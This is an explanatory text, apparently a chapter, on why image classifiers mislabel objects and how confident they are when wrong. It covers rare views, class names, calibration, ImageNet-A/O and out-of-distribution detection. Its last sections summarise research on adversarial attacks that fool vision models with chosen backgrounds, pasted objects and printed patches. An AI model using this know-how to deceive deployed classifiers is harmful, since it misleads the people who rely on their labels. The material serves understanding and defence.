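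Rare things may also be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on about 130,000 photographs of 290 of the least frequent concepts. All 40 did worse on this set than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Part of the drop probably reflects resemblance between concepts, since the set includes the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which are easy to confuse with other snakes and birds however many examples a model has. The drop was also smaller for stronger models. Among the high-capacity ones, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

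Someone investigating a commercial model usually can't inspect its training data. Counting examples of the object or view in a public web collection is a reasonable substitute, because concept frequencies are similar across such collections. Udandarao and colleagues compared four collections and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. Parashar and colleagues also found that classes rare in LAION were hard for CLIP and MetaCLIP, whose training data is private. The substitute works less well for a model trained on images from a port's own cameras.

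### Finding the nearest training images

A class can have thousands of examples and still lack a particular view, so the next step is to look at the training images most similar to the misclassified one. Peychev and colleagues find out-of-vocabulary errors by retrieving the ten nearest images with CLIP, and the same method works here.

For a schooner with bare masts, if all ten images also show schooners with bare masts, the view was not rare and the error has another cause. If they show bare-masted vessels with other labels, the training images included the view but few schooners in it. If none of them show bare-masted vessels, the view was probably missing from the training images.

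The search can mislead if it uses the network that made the error. A network that responds strongly to spray will retrieve other pictures of spray, whatever vessel they contain. It is safer to use a different network and repeat the search with the background blanked out. Even then, ten images are weak evidence of how common a view is. A person can estimate that by checking a random sample of the schooner photographs. If 4 out of 200 have bare masts, a class of 1,300 contains roughly 26 such pictures.

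Some of this work already exists for ImageNet. In ImageNet-X, which Peychev and colleagues point to, Idrissi and colleagues recorded how individual images differ from what is typical of their class, including in pose, background and lighting. Peychev and colleagues also found that models trained on larger collections make fewer severe errors than other models of the same accuracy. A possible explanation, which their comparison did not test, is that larger collections include more of the unusual forms of each object.

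### Varying the view

Changing the view of an object and comparing the classifier's scores can test whether a view missing from training caused an error. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) did this in *Strike (with) a Pose*, using detailed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, on a plain background. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier of the time, was right on 83% of renderings from common viewpoints. When they placed the objects at random angles, positions and distances, it was right only 3.09% of the time for the typical object. In one example, it gave the label "fireboat" with 98% confidence, although none of the 30 objects was a boat.

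The 3.09% understates the classifier's accuracy in ordinary use, because a random pose can turn a bus upside down, make it tiny or push part of it out of the frame. Small rotations are more relevant to a photograph of a boat. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one angle at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees. Many rotations of that size don't cause errors, but a schooner that swings slightly at anchor could get a different label.

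They also checked whether the renderings themselves were causing the errors. They collected 150 real photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and reproduced the poses with their 3D models. The classifier failed on 98.3% of the renderings based on photographs that looked unlike ImageNet's pictures, but on only about 55% of those based on photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures. The 98.3% figure is weak evidence alone, because the classifier failed on nearly all random poses anyway. The gap between the two rates is better evidence that unusual poses also cause errors in real photographs.

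Alcorn and colleagues also trained AlexNet, an older classifier, on random poses of the 30 objects, and its error rate on those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On new poses of seven different 3D models from the same classes, it was still wrong 89.2% of the time. Training a network on photographs of one schooner from every side may therefore do little to help it recognize other schooners.

Barbu and colleagues extended the question to real photographs with ObjectNet, a 2019 test set with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of everyday object, 113 of which match ImageNet classes, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). The paper *ObjectNet* reports that performance fell by 40 to 45% compared with other test sets.

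The drop cannot be attributed to viewpoint alone, because the backgrounds changed too. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) adds that Barbu and colleagues ran the classifiers on whole, cluttered scenes instead of cropping the images to the object. Cropping did raise accuracy in a later test by Janouskova and colleagues, but only to 39.3%. Wrong labels explain very little of the drop, since Volkov and colleagues estimated that 436 images were mislabeled, or 2.3% of those that match ImageNet classes.

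In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested the effect of viewpoint alone by comparing 38 newer networks on synthetic objects. Accuracy fell by 29.5% on average when the objects were not upright. For the best network, trained on the very large JFT-300M collection, it fell by 14.5%. Networks trained on very large collections generally did much better than the rest, as one would expect if missing views were a large part of the problem.

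An unusual view can also hide the features that identify an object. If a camera faces a schooner's bow and one mast stands behind the other, nobody can tell which is shorter, and more training photographs would not help. Researchers can test whether a view hides too much by showing the picture to people. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and image models 147 images made from 3D models of 51 kinds of object, without backgrounds, and had them choose between two names for each image.

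With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects, so the images contained enough information to recognize them. The best of five networks trained only for vision got 70.1% right, where guessing would give 50%. All five had been perfect or nearly perfect on upright objects. Ollikka and colleagues had chosen about half of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong, which could have biased the test against networks in general. On the other half, people were still nearly perfect and the best vision network got 82% right.

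Among the multimodal models, GPT-4, Claude and SigLIP lost a lot of accuracy on rotated objects, but Gemini 1.5 Flash was right on 97.7%, so difficulty with unusual poses isn't inherent to image models. Outsiders can't inspect Gemini's training images, so they can't tell whether it was trained on more examples of such views or learned more from them. The scores are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot would misname a boat seen from above, because the models date from 2024 and two-choice questions are easy.

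*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), a more recent benchmark paper, tests unusual combinations instead of poses and reports that multimodal models still have systematic trouble classifying objects that rarely appear together. On its questions about object colour, most models were right only about 30% of the time.

The easiest way to vary the view of a real schooner is to film it from a boat that circles it and run the classifier on frames taken about every 10 degrees. A 3D model of a similar vessel on a plain background is a cleaner test, because the background stays the same as the angle changes. If the log-odds favour "schooner" from the side and "fireboat" only from the bow, the view is the likely cause. If they favour "fireboat" from every angle, the view matters less than the class or this particular vessel.

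One correct frame out of many is weak evidence that a model can recognise the vessel. *Objaverse* (2022) reports that CLIP models recognise an object in at least one of twelve orientations much more often than in a single random orientation, and concludes that the models are overfitted to standard views. But a model that was partly guessing would also score higher with twelve attempts, so the log-odds for the whole series of frames are more informative than the best frame alone.

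### Varying the name

If a model takes class names as input, the name itself may cause the error. In CLIP, the name determines the embedding that the photograph must match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* gives the example of "boxer", which is a breed of dog in one test set but could equally mean an athlete. Supervised classifiers don't have this problem, because their classes are only positions on a list and renaming one doesn't change any score.

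*On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) reports that half of ImageNet's word labels also belong to another concept in WordNet. In its experiments with an earlier kind of text-based classifier, accuracy was much higher for classes that matched the main meaning of their name. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes two classes that both use the word "maillot", one defined as tights for dancers and the other as a woman's swimsuit. CLIP's developers wrote their own version of the ImageNet names, apparently because they knew of such problems.

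The clearest test concerns "crane", the name of two ImageNet classes, a machine and a bird. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) reports that, with a simple name-based baseline, a CLIP-style model correctly classified 0% of the machines and 46% of the birds. When a language model wrote the descriptions from the WordNet meanings, accuracy rose to 76% and 78%. Two classes with identical text get the same score on every photograph, so a fixed rule for breaking ties could easily leave one class with no correct predictions.

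"Schooner" should be a milder case, since only the sailing vessel is on the list under that name. But the word also means a beer glass, and that meaning can still shift the text embedding away from photographs of boats. In the earlier example, the similarity score for "schooner" was only 0.011 higher than for "fireboat", so the two names would tie if the second meaning lowered the "schooner" score by that much.

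A name can also be too broad or too rare. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) examines 12,605 ImageNet photographs, a quarter of the test set, for which the recorded label was among CLIP's five best guesses but not its first. CLIP misclassified most of the photographs labelled "balloon" when given that name, and changing it to "hot-air balloon" often corrected such errors. Parashar and colleagues replaced each name with its most frequent synonym in LAION's captions, such as "ATM" for "cash machine". This raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.6% on a collection of flowers, but only from 62.9% to 63.6% on ImageNet, whose names CLIP's developers had already revised.

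For the harbour photograph, the tester can compare "a photo of a schooner" with "a photo of a schooner, a type of boat". *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification* (2024) recommends the same kind of clarification, such as "bass fish" for "bass". The tester should also add "a type of boat" to "fireboat" and every other vessel on the list, because uneven naming can itself cause errors. CLIP has labelled pictures of screws "metal nail", possibly because only one of the two names had an adjective.

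If the clearer name raises the log-odds of "schooner" by more than the model's original deficit, the label changes, and the wording was at least part of the cause of the error. The new name also needs testing on photographs of fireboats, because a wording that raises the score of "schooner" for every boat would correct this error and cause others. If the embedding of "a photo of a schooner" is much closer to that of a prompt naming the beer glass than to that of "a type of boat", the model probably learned the word mainly as the name of the glass.

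## Finding out why a wrong answer was confident

In the earlier calculation, which counted only two classes, the model labelled the harbour photograph "fireboat" with 87% confidence. The score can still be sound even though the answer was wrong. If the model is well calibrated, about 13 of every 100 answers it gives at 87% confidence are wrong, and the schooner may be one of them.

Whether that description is fair depends on where the photographs come from. The 87% combines odds of 3 to 1 for "schooner" from the vessel with 20 to 1 for "fireboat" from the spray. Among photographs with the same mix as the training images, "fireboat" is correct for 87% of pictures like this one. In a port with equal numbers of both vessels, where the fountain appears behind schooners as often as behind fireboats, the spray carries no information, so "fireboat" is correct only 25% of the time. The model still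 returns 87%, because nothing in the picture shows that the mix has changed.

Other things can also raise the score of a wrong label, and each needs its own check.

### Forced choice

Softmax scores depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 9 and 6 give the first class a score of 95%, and so do logits of −4 and −7. Cross-entropy also ignores the level the logits share, so training gives that level no fixed meaning, and low logits for both classes do not reliably indicate weak evidence for both.

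A closed vocabulary also has no logit for "none of these". If "yawl" beats all the other names by a wide margin on a photograph of a ketch, it gets nearly 100%. The score then shows only which of the available names fits best, which is narrower than what the user wanted to know. Vasudevan and colleagues' model made a forced choice when it labelled a chinchilla "hamster".

With a vision-language model, the tester can check this in a minute by adding "ketch" to the list and running the photograph again. If the score for "yawl" drops sharply, it was high mostly because "ketch" was missing. In the harbour example, both names are already on the list, so a missing name cannot explain the error.

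### Training after the answers are right

Cross-entropy can keep falling after a network has the right label for every training image. Suppose "schooner" leads "fireboat" by 3 on a training photograph of a schooner, which gives a penalty of 0.049. If training doubles every weight and constant in the last layer, the lead grows to 6 and the penalty drops to 0.0025. The doubling also affects every other photograph. On the harbour picture, it raises the lead of "fireboat" from 1.9 to 3.8 and the confidence from 87% to 98%.

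*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy got worse because its probabilities were becoming less accurate.

They also found more overconfidence in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. They don't claim that any of these caused the overconfidence.

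This kind of overconfidence should show up on ordinary photographs as well as puzzling ones, so a tester can check for it by comparing the model's average confidence with its accuracy on a few hundred ordinary pictures of boats. If the two match, something particular to the harbour photograph probably caused the 87% confidence.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a common kind, become more confident as pictures become less like anything in training. Ideally, their scores would move towards an even split instead.

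A ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero between its layers and otherwise uses only weighted sums and similar operations. This divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions and none of them has dents, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

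$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The lead of the top class over any rival grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax share approaches 100%. The proof needs only a mild condition, that no two classes have the same $v$ in a region, and it holds for almost every starting input.

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, cannot prevent this. Dividing by 2 halves the top logit's lead, but doubling $\alpha$ restores it. Some other classifiers avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples.

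The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, so $\alpha$ cannot grow forever. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on valid pictures too. The table gives the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so an even split would be 10%. The last column is for a second network that also trained on noise pictures, with a penalty for high confidence on them and on the nearby variants where its confidence was highest.

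| Pictures shown | Standard training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

With standard training, confidence was lower on unfamiliar pictures but still far above 10%. Training with noise solved this problem for noise and mostly solved it for house numbers, but made almost no difference for photographs of other objects and scenes. Those photographs resemble the training pictures in their colours, edges and textures, as a harbour photograph would. Distance from the training data is therefore a more plausible cause of high confidence on a frame from a broken camera than on a clear picture of a schooner.

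*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to the network in a particular way prevents the effect in Hein and colleagues' theorem. As the input moves away from the training data, probability shifts from the original classes to the extra one. The proof does not establish how the network scores unfamiliar photographs that lie close to the training data.

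### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

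Here $B_m$ is one of $M$ bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with about 95% confidence, and 90% of them are right. It gives another 400 with about 70% confidence, and 70% of those are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0, or 3 percentage points.

The result depends on how many bins the tester uses. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of answers, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Wrong labels also distort the result. A model that correctly answers "yawl" with 99% confidence looks overconfident if the image is mislabeled "schooner".

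Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern networks were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. Most of the networks they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a small network of an old design had an ECE of 4.85%, compared with 16.53% for a 110-layer network.

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. The best-calibrated models included vision transformers, a newer design that was also among the most accurate. Model size and the amount of training data did not fully explain the differences. After temperature scaling had removed its average over- or underconfidence, one model had an ECE of about 1.8% whether it had first trained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. For a larger model of the same family, ECE varied between 2.4% and 3.1%,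 with no steady trend as the training data grew. Calibration still got worse on blurred or otherwise damaged pictures, but more slowly in the newer designs.

Two findings on CLIP's calibration differ, but both could be true. Minderer and colleagues call CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, which is a comparison with other models. LeVine and colleagues, cited in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), found it miscalibrated when classifying from names alone. CLIP's percentages also change with the list of names, so measuring calibration with the user's own list is more useful than a general verdict. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes from the conflicting 2017 and 2021 results that the literature has no agreed view on how well modern networks are calibrated.

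These studies measured softmax scores, so they don't apply to a percentage that a multimodal language model writes in its answer. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) cites MVC-Bench, a benchmark for medical vision-language models. A user can also apply the ECE procedure to written percentages by asking the model about a few hundred photographs with known labels and comparing the percentages it gives with the share of answers that are right.

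Repeating a question many times measures only how consistent a model's answers are. A model may answer "fireboat" in 19 out of 20 runs because the spray in the image misleads it every time.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for a model that is too confident overall is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

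If two classes have logits that differ by 3, the leading class gets $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%, at $T=1$. At $T=2$ the difference is 1.5, and the share falls to 82%. The order of the logits stays the same, so an image wrongly labeled "fireboat" keeps that label with a lower score.

To choose $T$, one finds the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled photographs that the model did not train on. This takes a fraction of a second. It reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of another large network, ResNet-152, from 5.48% to 1.86% on ImageNet. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.49%, because it fitted chance patterns in a small sample. The success of a single number suggests that most of the excess confidence was spread evenly over the test pictures.

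Guo and colleagues assume that the photographs used to choose $T$ come from the same distribution as those the model will classify, but this isn't true in a port with a new fountain.

### Good calibration overall, bad calibration on atypical images

Suppose a model labels 1,000 photographs of boats, each with 90% confidence. Of the photographs, 900 are ordinary and 100 are atypical, for example because the sails are down.

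| Photographs | Number | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 860 | 95.6% | 90% |
| Atypical | 100 | 40 | 40.0% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90.0% | 90% |

All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero. Yet the model is overconfident by 50 points on the atypical photographs. It is slightly underconfident on the 900 easy pictures, which offsets this in the overall average. Averaging the absolute gaps for the two groups, weighted by size, gives 10 points instead of zero. *Beyond calibration* (2022) is about estimating a related quantity, the grouping loss, which arises when answers with the same confidence score have different chances of being right.

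Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it moves all 1,000 scores together, and it can make the problem worse. If someone chose $T$ using only ordinary photographs, the best value with two classes would be about 0.72, which would raise every score from 90% to 95.6%. The ordinary photographs would then be perfectly calibrated, but the overconfidence on the atypical ones would grow to almost 56 percentage points.

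The remedy is to measure calibration separately by context and by rarity.

1. Collect photographs from the place where the model is in use, and have people who know boats check the labels.
2. Without looking at the model's answers, sort the photographs by context (spray or no spray, harbour or open sea) and by view (sails up or down, side or bow).
3. Search the training images for similar pictures, and separate the photographs with many close matches from those with few.
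4. In each group, compare average confidence with accuracy, using several confidence bins if the group is large enough.

Accuracy estimates are imprecise when they are based on few photographs. If the model is right on 40 of 100 photographs, its true accuracy on such pictures is probably between 31% and 50%. If it is right on 4 of 10, the range is 17% to 69%.

Measuring rarity by the true class, with all the schooners in one group, can make a well-calibrated model look faulty. In the earlier example of 1,000 hazy harbour photographs, 900 showed fireboats and 100 showed schooners, and nobody could tell them apart. A model that answers "fireboat" with 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated on anything visible in those pictures, yet it is wrong about every schooner with that same confidence. The true class isn't available to the model when it sets its score, but a better score could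 take into account spray, bare masts and a lack of similar training images. Accuracy by true class is still worth reporting, as long as readers don't mistake a low figure for a fault in calibration.

Comparing overconfidence across groups of photographs helps to find the cause. If the model is about equally overconfident in every group, this suggests that training pushed all the scores too high. If it is overconfident only on photographs with spray, spray is probably a weaker sign of a fireboat in this port than it was in the training images. If it is overconfident only on photographs with few similar training images, the view or the object was probably rare in training.

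### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built two test sets of unaltered photographs that reliably fool classifiers. ImageNet-A contains objects that are on the list of classes, and ImageNet-O contains objects that are not.

The ImageNet-A researchers chose 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that confusing them would be a clear mistake, and downloaded photographs of them from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran two versions of the classifier ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. If either version classified any crop correctly, or gave the correct class a probability above 15%, they discarded the photograph. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, and then picked clear photographs by hand. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, then to a shortlist of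 1,452, and finally to 80.

"Schooner" is one of the 200 classes, but "fireboat" is not, so a model restricted to those classes could not repeat the harbour error of labelling the schooner a fireboat.

A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, though ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. The score is low partly because the filter removed images that a ResNet-50 could recognise. Results from other designs are better evidence that the pictures are hard for classifiers in general. DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%, ResNet-152 scored 6.05%, and DeiT-base, an early vision transformer, scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right.

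Newer models do considerably better. In Volkov and colleagues' 2026 check for wrong labels, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2 both gave the recorded label on the same 3,000 or so of the 7,500 photographs, so each matched at least 40%. Each probably scored higher, because it may also match the label where the other doesn't. Vasudevan and colleagues warn that a test set may be easy for later models if researchers used earlier models to choose its pictures, so a rising score on ImageNet-A doesn't prove that a model handles all unusual photographs better.

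ImageNet-A mainly tests accuracy. Its filter selected images for which the model had low confidence in the right label, but did not require high confidence in a wrong one. ImageNet-O tests confidence directly. Hendrycks and colleagues took the larger ImageNet-22K collection, removed everything that belongs to ImageNet-1k, and kept images to which a ResNet-50 gave some ImageNet-1k label with high confidence. They then selected 2,000 of these by hand. Any label the model chooses for these images is wrong, because the right one is not among its options.

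ImageNet-O tests whether a model is less confident on pictures of unlisted objects than on 10,000 ordinary pictures from 200 listed classes, including "fireboat". The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the pictures of unlisted objects rank as the least confident. Random ranking gives 16.67%, the share of those pictures in the mix, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, ResNet-152 18.0% and DeiT-base 24.8%. For these models, high confidence was almost no evidence that the object was on the list. Measuring confidence by the largest raw logit instead of the softmax share gave slightly worse results on average across more than ten models.

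Those pictures are extreme cases by design, so the scores don't show how often an ordinary photograph of an unlisted boat would get a confident label. Still, they are enough to show that high confidence doesn't prove the right name was available.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Many methods try to flag unfamiliar images before anyone acts on the label. Most score each image for familiarity and set a threshold that lets 95% of familiar images pass. A method works better when fewer unfamiliar images also pass.

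*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, May 2026) describes a method that uses the combination of objects in a picture. The method divide the image's features among six "slots", each of which tends to cover one object or region. A classifier gives each slot a class name, and the program counts the names. For example, a picture might have four slots labeled "schooner" and two labeled "fountain". The program then compares this count with those it recorded for the training images and treats three cases differently.

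- If all slots agree on one name, the familiarity score is the confidence for the whole picture multiplied by that of the most confident slot. Both must be high for the picture to pass easily.
- If the names differ but the same count occurred in training, the score combines the confidence of the leading name with that of each other name.
- If the count never occurred in training, the score is the confidence of the most confident slot alone.

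The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that passed when the method used features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. The last column gives the best result among nine other methods, and the best method varies by row.

| Unfamiliar images | Object co-occurrence | Best of nine others |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (classes close to ImageNet-1k's) | 78.4% | 79.3% |
| NINCO (pictures checked by hand) | 57.7% | 54.4% |
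| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 28.6% | 28.9% |
| Textures | 18.4% | 12.6% |
| iNaturalist (wild species) | 10.4% | 12.0% |
| Average | 38.7% | 40.5% |

The new method has the best average, but by less than two points, and it does worst on the case that matters most for boats, which is an unlisted class that closely resembles a listed one, as a ketch resembles a yawl. It accepted nearly four in five images from the SSB-hard classes, which are of this kind, as familiar. If a port had 1,000 photographs, 50 of ketches and the rest of listed vessels, then at the SSB-hard rate the program would accept about 39 of the ketches as familiar. It would flag the other 11, along with about 48 listed vessels flagged by mistake.

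Co-occurrence also seems to contribute less than the title suggests. In a smaller test with 200 classes, the average share of unfamiliar images that passed fell from 36.0% to 30.7% when Dai and colleagues trained the slots to reconstruct the image features. Adding the three-part scoring then lowered it only to 28.2%. Without the reconstruction step, the scoring made detection worse.

The names in the slots also don't reliably list what is in the picture. In one example, a photograph of a kelpie, a dog breed, produced "slug" and "stick insect", partly from the background. The method works best with six slots, and with more it splits single objects into pieces. Dai and colleagues also report mediocre results on small objects, which would include a schooner near the horizon.

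Detection became less reliable when the familiar images varied more. When Dai and colleagues also counted blurred photographs, drawings and newly collected pictures of listed classes as familiar, the average share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar rose from 38.7% to 55.7%. It is hard to set a threshold that accepts a photograph of a schooner in fog but still rejects a clear photograph of a ketch.

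That test also shows a limit that all such detectors share. They are meant to find objects from outside the list, and a schooner is on the list, so the harbour photograph is supposed to pass even when the model labels it a fireboat. It would pass if all six slots output "fireboat" with high confidence. A detector might flag the picture because schooners and fountains rarely appear together, but the flag would count as a mistake on a benchmark of this kind.

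## How deliberate attacks use the same weaknesses

In the harbour example, the vessel's appearance gave log-odds of 1.1 for "schooner" against "fireboat", and the fountain's spray lowered them to −1.9. An attacker who wants the wrong label has to get the log-odds below zero. They can pick a photograph the model already misclassifies, choose the background, add an object, a printed patch or written words, or change the pixels slightly.

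Training fixes the frequency term, so an attacker who controls only the picture cannot change it, but a rare class is easier to attack. If schooners were rare enough in training, the model mislabels even a plain photograph of one on grey water.

The best-known experiments on these methods date from 2017 to 2021, so their success rates are a poor guide to how easily someone could fool a current model.

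### Choosing a photograph that already fails

The simplest attack uses an unaltered photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that attackers could reuse the natural errors in ImageNet-A because different networks consistently fail on the same photographs. An attacker could therefore find a picture that a public classifier gets wrong and submit it to a private classifier without knowing that classifier's weights.

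This attack uses a picture for which the sum in the log-odds formula already favours the wrong class, often because of an ordinary association from the training photographs. The attacker doesn't need to push any of the terms. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Their ResNet-50 labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture showed neither a pumpkin nor a carved face.

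If someone submitted the harbour photograph to fool a model, the image and the cause of the error would be the same as in an innocent mistake. But the attacker would have little control over the result. Networks that fail on the same photograph may give different wrong answers, and pictures of one swimming alligator were classified as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Newer models also misclassify fewer of the ImageNet-A photographs.

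### Choosing the background

An attacker who can edit the picture or choose where to take it can look for the background that most misleads the classifier. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle, fish and insect, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the class that the background came from.

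Random backgrounds did far less damage. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes correctly classified 75.6% of objects on random backgrounds, compared with 89.9% when the background came from another picture of the same class. Attackers do more damage because they can search for a background that works. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of all backgrounds would change the label of a particular schooner. An attacker who tries 100 unrelated backgrounds then has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 5% for a single random background.

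A few backgrounds were especially effective. The strongest insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. All the insect backgrounds together could do this for 66.55%, so the others added fairly little.

These backgrounds came from real photographs of insects, and the network had learned from such photographs to associate them with insects. An accidental error on an insect-like background would have the same cause. Xiao and colleagues also found that relying on backgrounds usually helps. In their unedited test pictures, the background rarely caused an error, and about 35% of the pictures were classified correctly only because of it. An attacker picks out the rare combinations in which a normally useful cue is misleading.

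The editing itself accounts for some of the errors. Even with a background from the right class, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.3% on the original pictures to 89.9%. The loss of accuracy also depended on the training data. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost only 6.0 points when random backgrounds replaced those of the right class, while the one trained on the nine classes lost 14.3. The network trained on all of ImageNet would probably have resisted more of the chosen backgrounds too.

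### Adding an object or a printed patch

An added object also works through the context term, and the cue can be hard to guess. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for such cues in a ResNet-50. They used a program to design patches that made the network label pictures of bees as "fly". The patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network classified a bee with colourful balls nearby as a fly.

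To test this idea with a natural object, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network labelled the original picture "bee" with 55% confidence and the edited one "fly" with 97%. Since "fly" had at most 45% before the edit and "bee" had at most 3% after it, the log-odds of bee against fly fell by at least 3.7, more than the 3.0 drop from the invented spray.

A real bee landing near a traffic light might cause the same error. Pasting in a picture is therefore a useful way to test what a model has learned, as is adding or removing a fountain behind a schooner.

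The result also shows a limit of the simple log-odds sum. The patches that turned traffic lights into flies looked different from those that turned bees into flies, so a cue's effect depended on the object it appeared with. Peng and colleagues' version of the formula includes this dependence in the combination term.

Casper and colleagues call their test of pasted objects a proof of concept. For most class pairs, they tried up to ten natural objects, and they showed the six pictures out of 50 in which the model's confidence in the target class rose most. These examples prove that such associations exist but do not show how often a pasted object would change a label.

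A designed patch can have a much larger effect than a natural object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) put a printed sticker on a table beside a banana. The ImageNet classifier VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. By the same reasoning as for the bee, the log-odds of banana against toaster fell by at least 8.

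A program had optimised the patch over many pictures, positions, sizes and angles, so that it would work whatever else was in view. Brown and colleagues also tested a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective. Casper and colleagues saw the same difference. When they pasted natural pictures of the target class into other photographs, the network gave that class an average confidence of only 0.24%. The patches must therefore be doing more than adding a second object to the scene.

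Brown and colleagues think the attack exploits training with one label per picture. Since only one name counts as correct, the network has to learn which item in a picture stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object. In terms of the logit formula, a program can search for a pattern that raises the "toaster" features further than a real toaster does.

The context term has no clear meaning as a ratio of frequencies for such a pattern, because the patch never appeared in training with either class. The network still computes a score from features it learned on real objects. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that the patch has features that look toaster-like to people. This fits the idea that the patch exaggerates real cues, though a resemblance is weak evidence for how the network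 responds.

The harbour error arises in the same way. The model can give only one label to an image containing a fountain and a schooner, as with the sticker and the banana, and it follows the stronger cue. The sticker was designed to mislead the model, whereas the fountain resembled a fireboat by chance.

Patches also work less well in conditions their designers didn't plan for. The toaster patch made by Brown and colleagues had some effect on a phone app they had not used in designing it, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. Casper and colleagues printed the ten best of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine objects. Confidence in the target class averaged 31% and varied widely between photographs.

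### Adding written words

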